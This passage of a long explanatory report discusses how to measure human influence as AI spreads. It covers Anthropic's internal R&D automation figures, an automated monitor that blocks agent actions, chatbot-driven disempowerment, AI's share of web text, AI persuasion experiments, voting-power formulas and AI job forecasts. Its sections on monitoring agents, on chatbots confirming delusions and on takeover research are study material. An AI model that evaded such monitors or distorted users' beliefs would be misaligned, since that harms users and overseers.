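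Using a different model for later ratings could create an apparent trend. In the exposure studies, GPT-5's scores were on average about twice GPT-4's for identical tasks. Anthropic could guard against this by having one model re-rate both the February and August records, and by having outsiders rate a sample without seeing the model's answers. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss as noise, but an outsider can't tell how much of it depends on the rater.

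According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods that would let other laboratories publish comparable figures. It also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems to monitor measures such as the 26% figure.

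Asking the staff would not necessarily be better. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR concluded the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers. By October, employees estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered those polls very weak evidence too, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

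METR's investigation is the closest thing to an outside check. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to internal data and interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as a research assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. This is compatible with the index, in which level 3 is by far the largest group and level 5 is empty. However, METR was mainly estimating how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's progress, so its investigation doesn't replicate the index.

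Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

Some of Anthropic's other figures resemble an override rate. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system, which reviews activity afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. The block rate of 0.002% mostly measures how often one piece of software stopped another. It doesn't show whether people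 would have agreed with the other 99.998% of decisions, because nobody asked them.

Anthropic has also published a comparison closer to the test for the loan officers, because it pairs an AI's choice with a person's. The best model's choice of next step in a research session beat the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news's summary of *When AI builds itself*. This is evidence about whose judgement was better, and it gives researchers a reason to defer to the model more often. To measure effective authority, Anthropic would also need to record how often researchers dropped their own choice after seeing the model's, including when their own was better.

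### Personal decisions

Outside work there is usually no signature or procedure to examine, so researchers have turned to conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

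By this definition, a person can hand over a decision without being disempowered. In one example, a person wants to protect a forest but has no time to write to the planners, so she has AI draft her public comment. She loses something only if the comment misstates her position, because her action then no longer reflects her values. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, also does not count as disempowerment unless a person needs the skill to understand the world or act on her values.

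A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three forms of disempowerment. For actions, one of the three forms, mild means the user asks for direction on minor decisions but keeps control, and moderate means the user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions. Where the potential was at least moderate, the model also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

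| Form | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

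The rates are low, but they could still represent many people. At 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The potential for disempowerment also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

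The severity cut-off affects which form looks most common. Distorted beliefs are the most common form at the severe level, but when Sharma and colleagues grouped moderate and severe cases, they had 13,172 conversations for actions and 7,200 for beliefs. Handing over a few significant decisions therefore seems more common than having Claude confirm a false belief, while handing over most of one's life is very rare.

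These ratings have the same weakness as the R&D Automation Index, since Claude models rated conversations with Claude. Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human labels and found that over 95% were within one severity level. This suggests that large errors were rare, but on a four-level scale, many moderate cases could still have been rated severe. The initial filter also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe.

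A larger limit is that conversations show the potential for harm but seldom the outcome. The 0.018% for actions is about 270 conversations, roughly 2% of those with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues think such figures are probably lower bounds, because they include only cases where the user returned to the same conversation and said what happened. If someone sends a message, loses a friend and never mentions it to Claude, the harm isn't recorded. The data also don't show whether a user would have written almost the same message without Claude. The true rate of harm could therefore be anywhere between the few confirmed cases and the much larger number of possible ones.

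The study also counts conversations rather than people, so someone who starts twenty conversations about the same break-up counts twenty times, while someone who has Claude write a hundred messages in one conversation counts once. It couldn't follow people across conversations, so it can't show what share of users hand over decisions or whether a person does so more over time.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, Sharma and colleagues found that the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topic can't fully explain the trend. But the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The trend is too uncertain to extrapolate, but it is a reason to keep measuring.

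User satisfaction would be a poor substitute for these measures. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that people had acted against their values, presumably because those users had noticed and regretted it. If someone is content to let an AI system decide for her, her rating won't show whether she was well served or badly misled.

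### "Solely automated" decisions in law

The law has to establish who made a decision, which might make it seem a firmer basis for counting. As adopted in 2016, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan can qualify. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it.

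The word "solely" makes the test yes or no, whereas effective authority is a matter of degree. Read literally, it would mean that none of the decisions in the loan example were solely automated, because a person signed all 1,000. European data protection authorities reject that reading. Their guidance requires meaningful rather than token oversight, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. British law has moved in the same direction since 2025, with a test of whether there was "meaningful human involvement". On that basis, the officer who checks has made 1,000 human decisions, while the officer who defers may have made very few, although their records look the same.

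The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The ruling brings the law closer to effective authority, because the court considered what determined the outcome as well as who signed. But the court set no minimum agreement rate, so it is unclear whether 99% would be enough, or 80%.

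Even a precise test would produce few statistics. The Regulation requires companies to tell the people affected about automated decisions of this kind, but not to publish how many they make. Complaints and court cases are more often public, but they arise only when someone suspects that software made the decision and has the means to challenge it.

Companies also have a reason to keep their decisions out of the legal category of solely automated decisions. A lender that used to issue loans automatically could hire one person to approve 1,000 a day and then report that it no longer makes any such decisions. A regulator who investigated might disagree, but until then the official count would fall to zero even though the software still decided as many loans as before.

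## Measuring whether people keep their influence

A measure of people's influence has to capture how much difference their choices make as well as who makes each decision, because some decisions change very little. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the loss of influence. Researchers have proxies, such as the share of webpages that AI wrote, and formal definitions that work better for a committee than for a country.

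### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* has the fullest list of proposed measures. In it, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Firms need people as workers and customers, so they have a reason to make what people want. That reason would weaken if AI did the work and people had less to spend.

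Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and those who serve can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens. Rentier states are the best historical evidence for the argument, but the parallel is partial. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, and even autocratic oil states need people to staff their police.

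Ideas, too, have depended on people to spread them, so a belief that badly harmed the communities holding it tended to disappear when those communities failed. AI systems that write and recommend content could keep such a belief in circulation with far fewer human followers.

These dependencies interact, which makes them harder to measure. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages. Household incomes would then look healthy, but people would depend for their income on a government that no longer relied on their taxes.

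### What the proposed measures would count

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. Standard national accounts divide income mainly between workers and owners, so they count income from an AI system as part of its owner's profits. Surveys of spending on AI would help only a little, because what a firm pays for AI is not the same as what AI produces.

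There is also no agreed rule for dividing output between a person and an AI system. Suppose an architect charges £10,000 for a house design and pays £20 for the AI software that did half the drawing. AI's share of the fee could be 0.2%, based on what the software cost, or 50%, based on how much of the drawing it did.

Even with an agreed rule, AI's share of GDP could fall while AI did more work. Suppose AI services account for £10 of every £100 that an economy produces. If their price falls by 90% and people use three times as much, they account for £3 out of £93, or about 3%. The share could also rise without people losing influence, for example if they chose to spend more on AI tutors and kept control of what the tutors taught. It also doesn't measure who owns the AI companies, which could be three families or everyone's pension funds.

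Another proposed measure is the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. The available data cover only part of this. Anthropic's figure of 26% describes research tasks at one company, and the Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, but not whether AI chose their suppliers. Anyone counting such decisions would first have to define "major" and "primarily".

Without a threshold for importance, routine choices could make up nearly all of the count. An online shop whose software resets 10,000 prices a day makes 3.65 million automated decisions a year. If the directors make 50 decisions a year, AI's share of the decisions is over 99.99%, even if those 50 include the pricing policy, the budget and the choice of software. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. This gives large purchases more weight, but the total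 would still rise if a hospital let software reorder bandages under a rule its managers wrote.

For politics, Kulveit and colleagues propose using the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. Legislatures publish their laws, so anyone can count words or cross-references, but these counts don't show whether AI caused a change or whether people understand the text. Tax law was hard to read long before language models existed, and a law may grow longer because its drafters added definitions and examples that make it clearer. The measure could also improve while people lost influence, for example if a minister had AI write a short, readable bill and parliament passed it without debate.

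The list also includes the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. The last of these is the closest of all the proposals to measuring influence itself, but Kulveit and colleagues do not explain how to measure it. They also propose measuring the share of widely consumed content made primarily by AI, for which far more data exist.

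### How much text AI writes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest recent estimate. It sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 in Common Crawl, a public web archive. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

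*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and one of the same detectors. It found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, but on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The latter figure is close to the 35% reported for newly published English-language websites in mid-2025 in *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, The Decoder's article on a study by Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University.

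Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that new AI-written articles briefly outnumbered new human-written ones in November 2024, and that the two have been roughly equal since. The marketing firm Graphite, which did the count, included only articles and lists.

| What the researchers counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Webpages in all languages (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | 24% |
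| English-language webpages (Bestvater and colleagues) | July 2026 | 10% |
| English-language webpages published since ChatGPT's release (Bestvater and colleagues) | July 2026 | Over 33% |
| Newly published English-language websites (The Decoder) | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| New articles and lists (Axios) | From late 2024 | About 50% |

Much of the variation comes from what each study sampled. Search Engine Journal points out that Pew included forums, homepages and category pages, where people have less use for AI than in articles. Samples of new pages also give higher figures than samples of the whole web, and the two figures can follow different trends. Suppose a web of 1,000 human-written pages gains 200 pages a year, half of them written by AI. AI's share of new pages stays at 50%, but its share of all pages rises from zero to 8% after one year and 19% after three.

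The gap between 24% and 10% is harder to explain, since both studies sampled old and new pages. Language can't be the reason, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Detector errors may account for part of it. If a detector catches a share *s* of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a share *e* of human-written ones, a flagged share *f* implies a true share of

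*p* = (*f* − *e*) ÷ (*s* − *e*)

Open Pangram, the detector Pew Research Center used, flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and Pew treats these as probably mostly false positives. If the detector caught 95% of AI text, the 10% that it flagged would imply a true share of 9.6%. For the true share to be 24%, it would have to catch only about 39% of AI text. That could happen with lightly edited text, but would be a poor result for text that AI wrote outright. The two studies probably also define AI text differently. Pew counted pages that AI wrote or substantially edited, and chose its threshold to match a commercial detector's results. Visokay and colleagues included text that a language model had revised, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

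Visokay and colleagues corrected their estimate for both kinds of error, and allowed the error rates to vary with language, type of site and length of text. The correction matters most outside English. One detector they tested caught only 15% of AI text in other languages, so they used that detector only on English pages. Some error probably remains, because their corrected estimates for 2019, when hardly anyone used language models, still range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on the group of websites. An error of that size would not explain the rise to 24%, but it could matter for a forecast with a threshold of 25%.

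Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of AI-written ones, according to *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds*. Those error rates would barely change an estimated AI share of 50%. However, Graphite measured the 0.6% only on articles it had generated with GPT-4o, so the detector may miss more text that comes from other models or that people have edited.

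For official and professional writing, the estimates are lower and older. By the third quarter of 2024, AI had helped write 13.7% of United Nations press releases, and about 20% of those from UN teams in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. In Pew's 2026 samples, only around 1% of pages on American government and university sites showed signs of AI authorship. But government websites hold many old pages, so this share may be low even if officials now use AI for most new ones.

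Every page counts equally in these figures, however many readers it has, so none of them measures AI's share of *widely consumed* content, as Kulveit and colleagues asked for. Visokay and colleagues come closest by grouping websites according to how many other important sites link to them. In the most central group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the least central group, which includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, the figure was 27.5%. If someone did 80% of her reading in the most central group and the rest in the least central one, about 15% of the pages she read would contain AI text. Links are only a rough guide to readership, but this suggests that 24% overstates AI's share of what people read.

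A 2022 Europol report cited by Axios estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The estimate was far too high for text, though including video and images might change the comparison.

### When AI persuades people

Persuasion experiments go further than counts of text because they measure whether people change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with AI about a neutral topic.

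| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the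 number of accurate ones.

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

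Persuasive conversations change a political outcome only if they reach enough people and the contest is close. Suppose a town has 100,000 voters and a campaign gets 5,000 of them to chat with its AI system for 15 minutes. If 2% of them later switch sides, the campaign takes 100 votes from its rival and the margin shifts by 200, which would decide only a very close election. The 2% is invented, because points on an attitude scale do not convert into votes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness, and that few people outside a paid study would talk to an AI system about policy for 14 minutes.

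If the rival campaign used an equally good system, the two effects might cancel out. The town would then elect the same candidate as it would have without AI, even though AI had replaced both campaigns' canvassers. An experiment on single conversations also can't show whose influence AI increases. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could give more power to whoever can afford the best systems or to the companies that build them. They also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals.

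The amount of AI-written content has the same weakness as a proxy. A council could publish a thousand AI-written pages that nobody reads, while a single AI-drafted clause in a planning law could affect every resident. The person who requested a text may also have decided everything it would argue. There is some evidence that AI changes the web's content as well as its authorship. The Imperial College study found that AI text made the web less varied in meaning and more positive in tone, but found no statistically significant evidence that it reduced factual accuracy or variety of style, according to infoDOCKET's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026). These results are closer to a measure of cultural influence, but they don't show whether readers came to think differently.

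### How often a choice changes the outcome

Political scientists define voting power more directly, as the probability that a person's vote changes the outcome if everyone else votes yes or no at random. In a committee of three that decides by majority, a member's vote changes the outcome only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time.

Suppose the committee also gives votes to two AI systems. If they vote independently, a person's vote decides the outcome when the other four votes split evenly, which has a probability of 6/16, or 37.5%. If the two systems are copies of the same model and always vote alike, people lose much more influence.

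| Committee | Voting power of each person | Voting power of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 50% | None |
| 3 people and 2 independent AI systems | 37.5% | 37.5% each |
| 3 people and 2 identical AI systems | 25% | 75% for the pair |

People hold three of the five votes in both committees with AI members, so counting the human members would not show the difference between 37.5% and 25%.

Moon and Boudreaux use a related idea, the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a choice if its members agree. They propose tracking how many such groups exist, how small they can be and who belongs to them. In the committee with two identical AI systems, the smallest decisive groups are the AI pair plus any one person, or all three people together. In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the loss of agency reaches its endpoint when a single minimal group is decisive for every choice.

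Voting power doesn't measure who decides what the committee votes on. If software discards 90 of 100 proposals before the meeting, each member of the all-human committee still has a voting power of 50%. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and treat it as a separate way for AI to reduce human agency. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes it as practically invisible because people never learn about the options that AI left out.

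### Counting the goals a person can reach

A recent definition from AI research starts from what people can achieve rather than how they vote. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, developed it as something for AI systems to increase, but it also works as a measure. A person's power, in bits, is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

where *g* is a possible goal and *C*(*g*) is roughly the probability that she would reach it if she tried, reduced if it would take a long time. The sum runs over all her possible goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2, which gives reliable options more weight than uncertain ones. Someone who could be sure of reaching any one of *k* goals has a power of log₂ *k*.

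Suppose a tenant could be certain of renting any one of eight flats. Ignoring delays, her power over where she lives is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If a letting agency's software stops showing her four of them, her power falls to 2 bits. If the software instead shows her all eight but would reject her application half the time, the squared probabilities add up to 8 × 0.5², or 2, and her power is 1 bit. Unlike voting power, this measure falls when software removes options, even if the tenant never finds out.

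To combine people into a total, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those with the least power:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

Here the sum runs over people, and the parameter ξ sets how much weight the least powerful receive. With ξ at 1, two people with 3 bits each have a total of 2, while a person with 5 bits and a person with 1 bit have a total of about 0.9, although the average is 3 bits in both cases. The total is hard to use for comparing countries, because doubling the population lowers it by one bit even if everyone's power stays the same.

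### Why these formulas do not scale to a society

Researchers have calculated voting power for bodies with written rules, such as the EU's Council of Ministers. A whole society has no equivalent list of voters, options and rules. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having "no defined locus of authority" and no explicit objectives. Humanity's goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people and countless institutions.

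Treating society as one large election would not help much either. If 100,001 voters choose at random, each has about a 1 in 400 chance of deciding the result. But real voters don't choose at random. In a country where 70% of people agree on something, voting power calculated from each voter's realistic chance of deciding the result would be close to zero, even if the government did exactly what most people wanted.

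Heitzig and Potham's measure requires even more information: a finite model of the possible states of the world, the probability of moving between them, and how people would behave when pursuing each goal. Heitzig and Potham leave practical estimation and testing to a companion paper. The researcher also has to list the possible goals, and the result depends on how they are listed. If the researcher splits each of the tenant's eight flats into "with a pet" and "without a pet", and she could have either, her measured power rises from 3 bits to 4 although nothing in her life has changed.

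### Assistance or displacement

The main objection to measures based on AI's share of anything is that AI acting on people's instructions may extend their influence. Boudreaux says his agency has grown with AI because he can now write apps and build simulations, which he never thought he could do. He also sets out his own ideas before asking a model, because he worries he'll tend to accept whatever it gives him.

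Definitions differ on whether AI acting on people's behalf counts as human influence. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* defines disempowerment as a loss of causal influence by "humans, or human-endorsed values". By that definition, an AI system that faithfully pursued goals people had endorsed could run a company without disempowering anyone, even though AI's share of corporate decisions would rise.

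Suppose a tenant who has never written to her council uses AI to complain about a broken lift, and the council repairs it. The share of AI-written letters has risen, and so has her influence. But if 10,000 tenants do the same, the council may use AI to sort and summarise the letters, and each letter may matter less than a handwritten one did before. A survey that asked tenants whether AI helped them make their case could show a gain even if the council had become less responsive.

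Kulveit and colleagues don't reject the objection. They themselves propose developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They also list, as an open research question, how to distinguish beneficial augmentation from "problematic displacement of human influence".

In reply to the more optimistic version of the objection, they argue that society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if each AI system followed its instructions. An obedient AI worker still makes a strike less effective, and an obedient AI police force still leaves the government needing fewer people's cooperation. The objection is therefore strongest for influence that people exert by giving instructions, and weaker for influence they have because others need them. The quality of the instructions matters as well. Sharma and colleagues, who studied people handing personal decisions to chatbots, warn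 that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if what they produced no longer reflected human values.

A possible test is to change what people ask for and see whether the outcome changes. A council could give its AI system two sets of letters, one asking for a new bus route and one for a park, and check whether its recommendations differ. If they did, residents would still have some influence through the system. The test is practical for one council's software but not for a whole country, because nobody can give a country's people two different sets of wishes and compare the outcomes.

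### One index or several

Some researchers want a single number for all these domains, because it would be easier to follow over time and harder for politicians to ignore. The Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, is a successful example from another field. An index of influence would need a common scale for wages, culture and elections, and a rule for combining them.

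The rule for combining scores from different areas can determine whether people appear to have kept their influence. Suppose human influence scores 70 out of 100 in each of the economy, culture and politics, and ten years later the scores are 90, 90 and 30. The average is still 70, but the lowest score has fallen from 70 to 30.

| Rule for combining the scores | Start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
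| Average, with half the weight on culture | 70 | 75 |
| Simple average | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 70 | 62 |
| Lowest score | 70 | 30 |

The same data can show a gain, no change, a moderate loss or a collapse, depending on how the scores for the economy, culture and the state are combined. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture matters more than the other systems because people form in it the values they use to govern the economy and the state, which would be a reason to give it extra weight. But if losing power in one domain makes it easier to lose power in the others, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the lowest score may be the best warning. Both are arguments about causes, and there isn't yet enough data to choose between them.

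*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in measuring the gap between AI's capabilities and society's ability to control them. Neither capabilities nor control has an agreed numerical scale, so the paper treats the gap as conceptual shorthand rather than a quantity to calculate.

Researchers who measure democracy have faced this choice for longer. International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) uses 155 indicators for 174 countries and reports on different aspects of democracy without combining them into a single index. *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* uses 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 on the general health of democracy, and follows guidelines for building composite indicators from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It measures how exposed a country is to future harm, so a high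 score would not mean that its citizens had already lost influence.

Separate indicators seem better than a combined number for now. Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how a change in one domain affects another, which a combined number would hide. The website *Tracking AI Influence* takes roughly this approach by gathering indicators for economic, cultural and social systems. However, few measures are available so far. *Metrics to Track Human Influence*, an entry in an online list of research gaps, includes only two resources: *Gradual Disempowerment* itself and the Anthropic Economic Index, which measures how people use one company's products.

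## Turning indicators into forecasts that can be checked

In spring 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Goldman Sachs expected a rise of about half a percentage point while workers adjusted, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. The US government publishes an unemployment rate every month, but no one can judge Amodei's forecast without first deciding what several of its words mean, and each decision can change the verdict.

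### Writing the rules for Amodei's forecast

A prediction that something *could* happen isn't wrong if it doesn't happen, so the forecast needs a probability. Suppose Amodei had said 30% and a sceptic 2%. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happened, Amodei would score 0.49 and the sceptic 0.96. If it didn't, they would score 0.09 and 0.0004. One event isn't enough to tell whether 30% was the right probability, but comparing scores over many forecasts shows who is generally more accurate.

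The rules then have to define an entry-level white-collar job. Age is easy to measure, so the definition could cover people aged 22 to 25 in management, professional and office occupations. That would leave out older people who have changed careers and include a 25-year-old who already manages a team.

With such a narrow definition, the predicted job losses would be too small to produce the predicted unemployment rate. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* uses payroll data in which workers aged 22 to 25 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI made up less than 5.7% of employees. This group is a rough stand-in for young white-collar workers. If half of them lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise by less than three percentage points, from under 5% in 2025 to under 8%. To reach 10%, AI would also have to displace many other workers, or "entry-level" would have to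 cover far more people.

"Half" could refer to posts, people or hires. Transformer writes that AI could "wipe out" the jobs, while Amodei, in a later essay quoted by Tawil, says AI could "displace" them. If an employer gives a junior post to an experienced employee because AI now does the simple work, a beginner loses an opportunity but the post still exists.

The measured decline in jobs also depends on the starting date. Amodei's five-year window ends in spring 2030, but the decline could be measured from his statement or from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The earlier baseline would include job losses that had already happened when he spoke.

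Unemployment has an official definition, but the rules for judging a forecast still have to specify how long it must stay high. The US rate passed 10% for a few months in 2020, during the pandemic, and a similar spike could satisfy a rule that sets no minimum duration. The official rate also leaves out graduates who stop looking for work or go back to university.

The next table applies two reasonable sets of rules to the same invented data. Both sets cover people aged 22 to 25 in the white-collar occupations listed above, from May 2025 to May 2030, and both require the jobs and unemployment parts of the forecast to come true.

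| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| What must fall by half | People employed | People hired per year |
| What happens | 8 million to 5.2 million (−35%) | 2 million to 0.9 million (−55%) |
| Unemployment must be at least 10% | On average over 12 months | In any one month |
| What happens | Highest average is 8.1% | Highest month is 10.3% |
| Verdict on the forecast | Wrong | Right |

Neither version requires AI to be the cause. The rules could test for this by comparing hiring in these occupations with hiring in less exposed ones. If hiring fell by 20% in the less exposed occupations, the relative gap would be 1 − 0.45 ÷ 0.80, or 44%, and the forecast would be wrong under version B as well. The result would still depend on the controls used, because adding one for education cut the Stanford estimate by half or more. Counting only the layoffs that employers attribute to AI would be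 simpler, but would miss every vacancy they left unfilled.

A sensible solution is to ask about the observable fall and the share due to AI as separate questions, and to fix the method for estimating that share in advance. A critic who rejects the method can then dispute the second answer and still accept the first.

### Separating AI progress from its effects

An employment forecast combines a judgement about how capable AI will become with one about how that would affect jobs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about the two separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The researchers came from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate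 predictions) and 401 members of the public.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. With slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take up to five days. With rapid progress, no freelance programmer, customer-service agent, paralegal or administrative worker can outperform it, and robots can do housework in any home. These abilities count only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate 47% and rapid 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%.

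The main labour question was about the participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The rate excludes people in the armed forces or in institutions such as prisons. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The table gives the median forecasts, first with everything taken into account and then assuming rapid AI progress.

| Group | 2030 | 2030, rapid progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid progress |
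|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Much of the expected decline is due to an ageing population rather than AI. To estimate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2050 forecasts for rapid progress (55.0%) and slow progress (59.2%). Applied to about 270 million people, the 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million. They round this to 10 million "lost jobs", though it is really 10 million fewer people working or looking for work. They acknowledge that the two scenarios would probably differ in other ways too, so AI may not cause the whole difference.

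Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030, far below Amodei's range. Economists could forecast this and still expect many people to be displaced, because someone who gives up looking for work lowers the participation rate but no longer counts as unemployed.

The sample is a reason for caution. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the underrepresented groups. This lowered the economists' headline 2050 forecast for rapid progress from 58% to 55%, a change of three points, compared with the 4.2 points attributed to AI.

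### What conditional forecasts can show

Two people can make the same overall forecast for opposite reasons. If *p* is the probability of rapid progress, *R* the expected participation rate if it happens and *N* the expected rate otherwise, the overall forecast is

*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *N*

Ada gives rapid AI progress a 50% chance and expects participation of 58% if it happens and 62% if it doesn't. Ben gives it only a 10% chance, but expects 51% if it happens and 61% if it doesn't. Both therefore forecast 60% overall. If AI does progress rapidly and participation falls to 52%, Ben's forecast of the effect was closer, while Ada's probability of rapid progress looks better. Their overall forecasts alone would show only that both were eight points too high.

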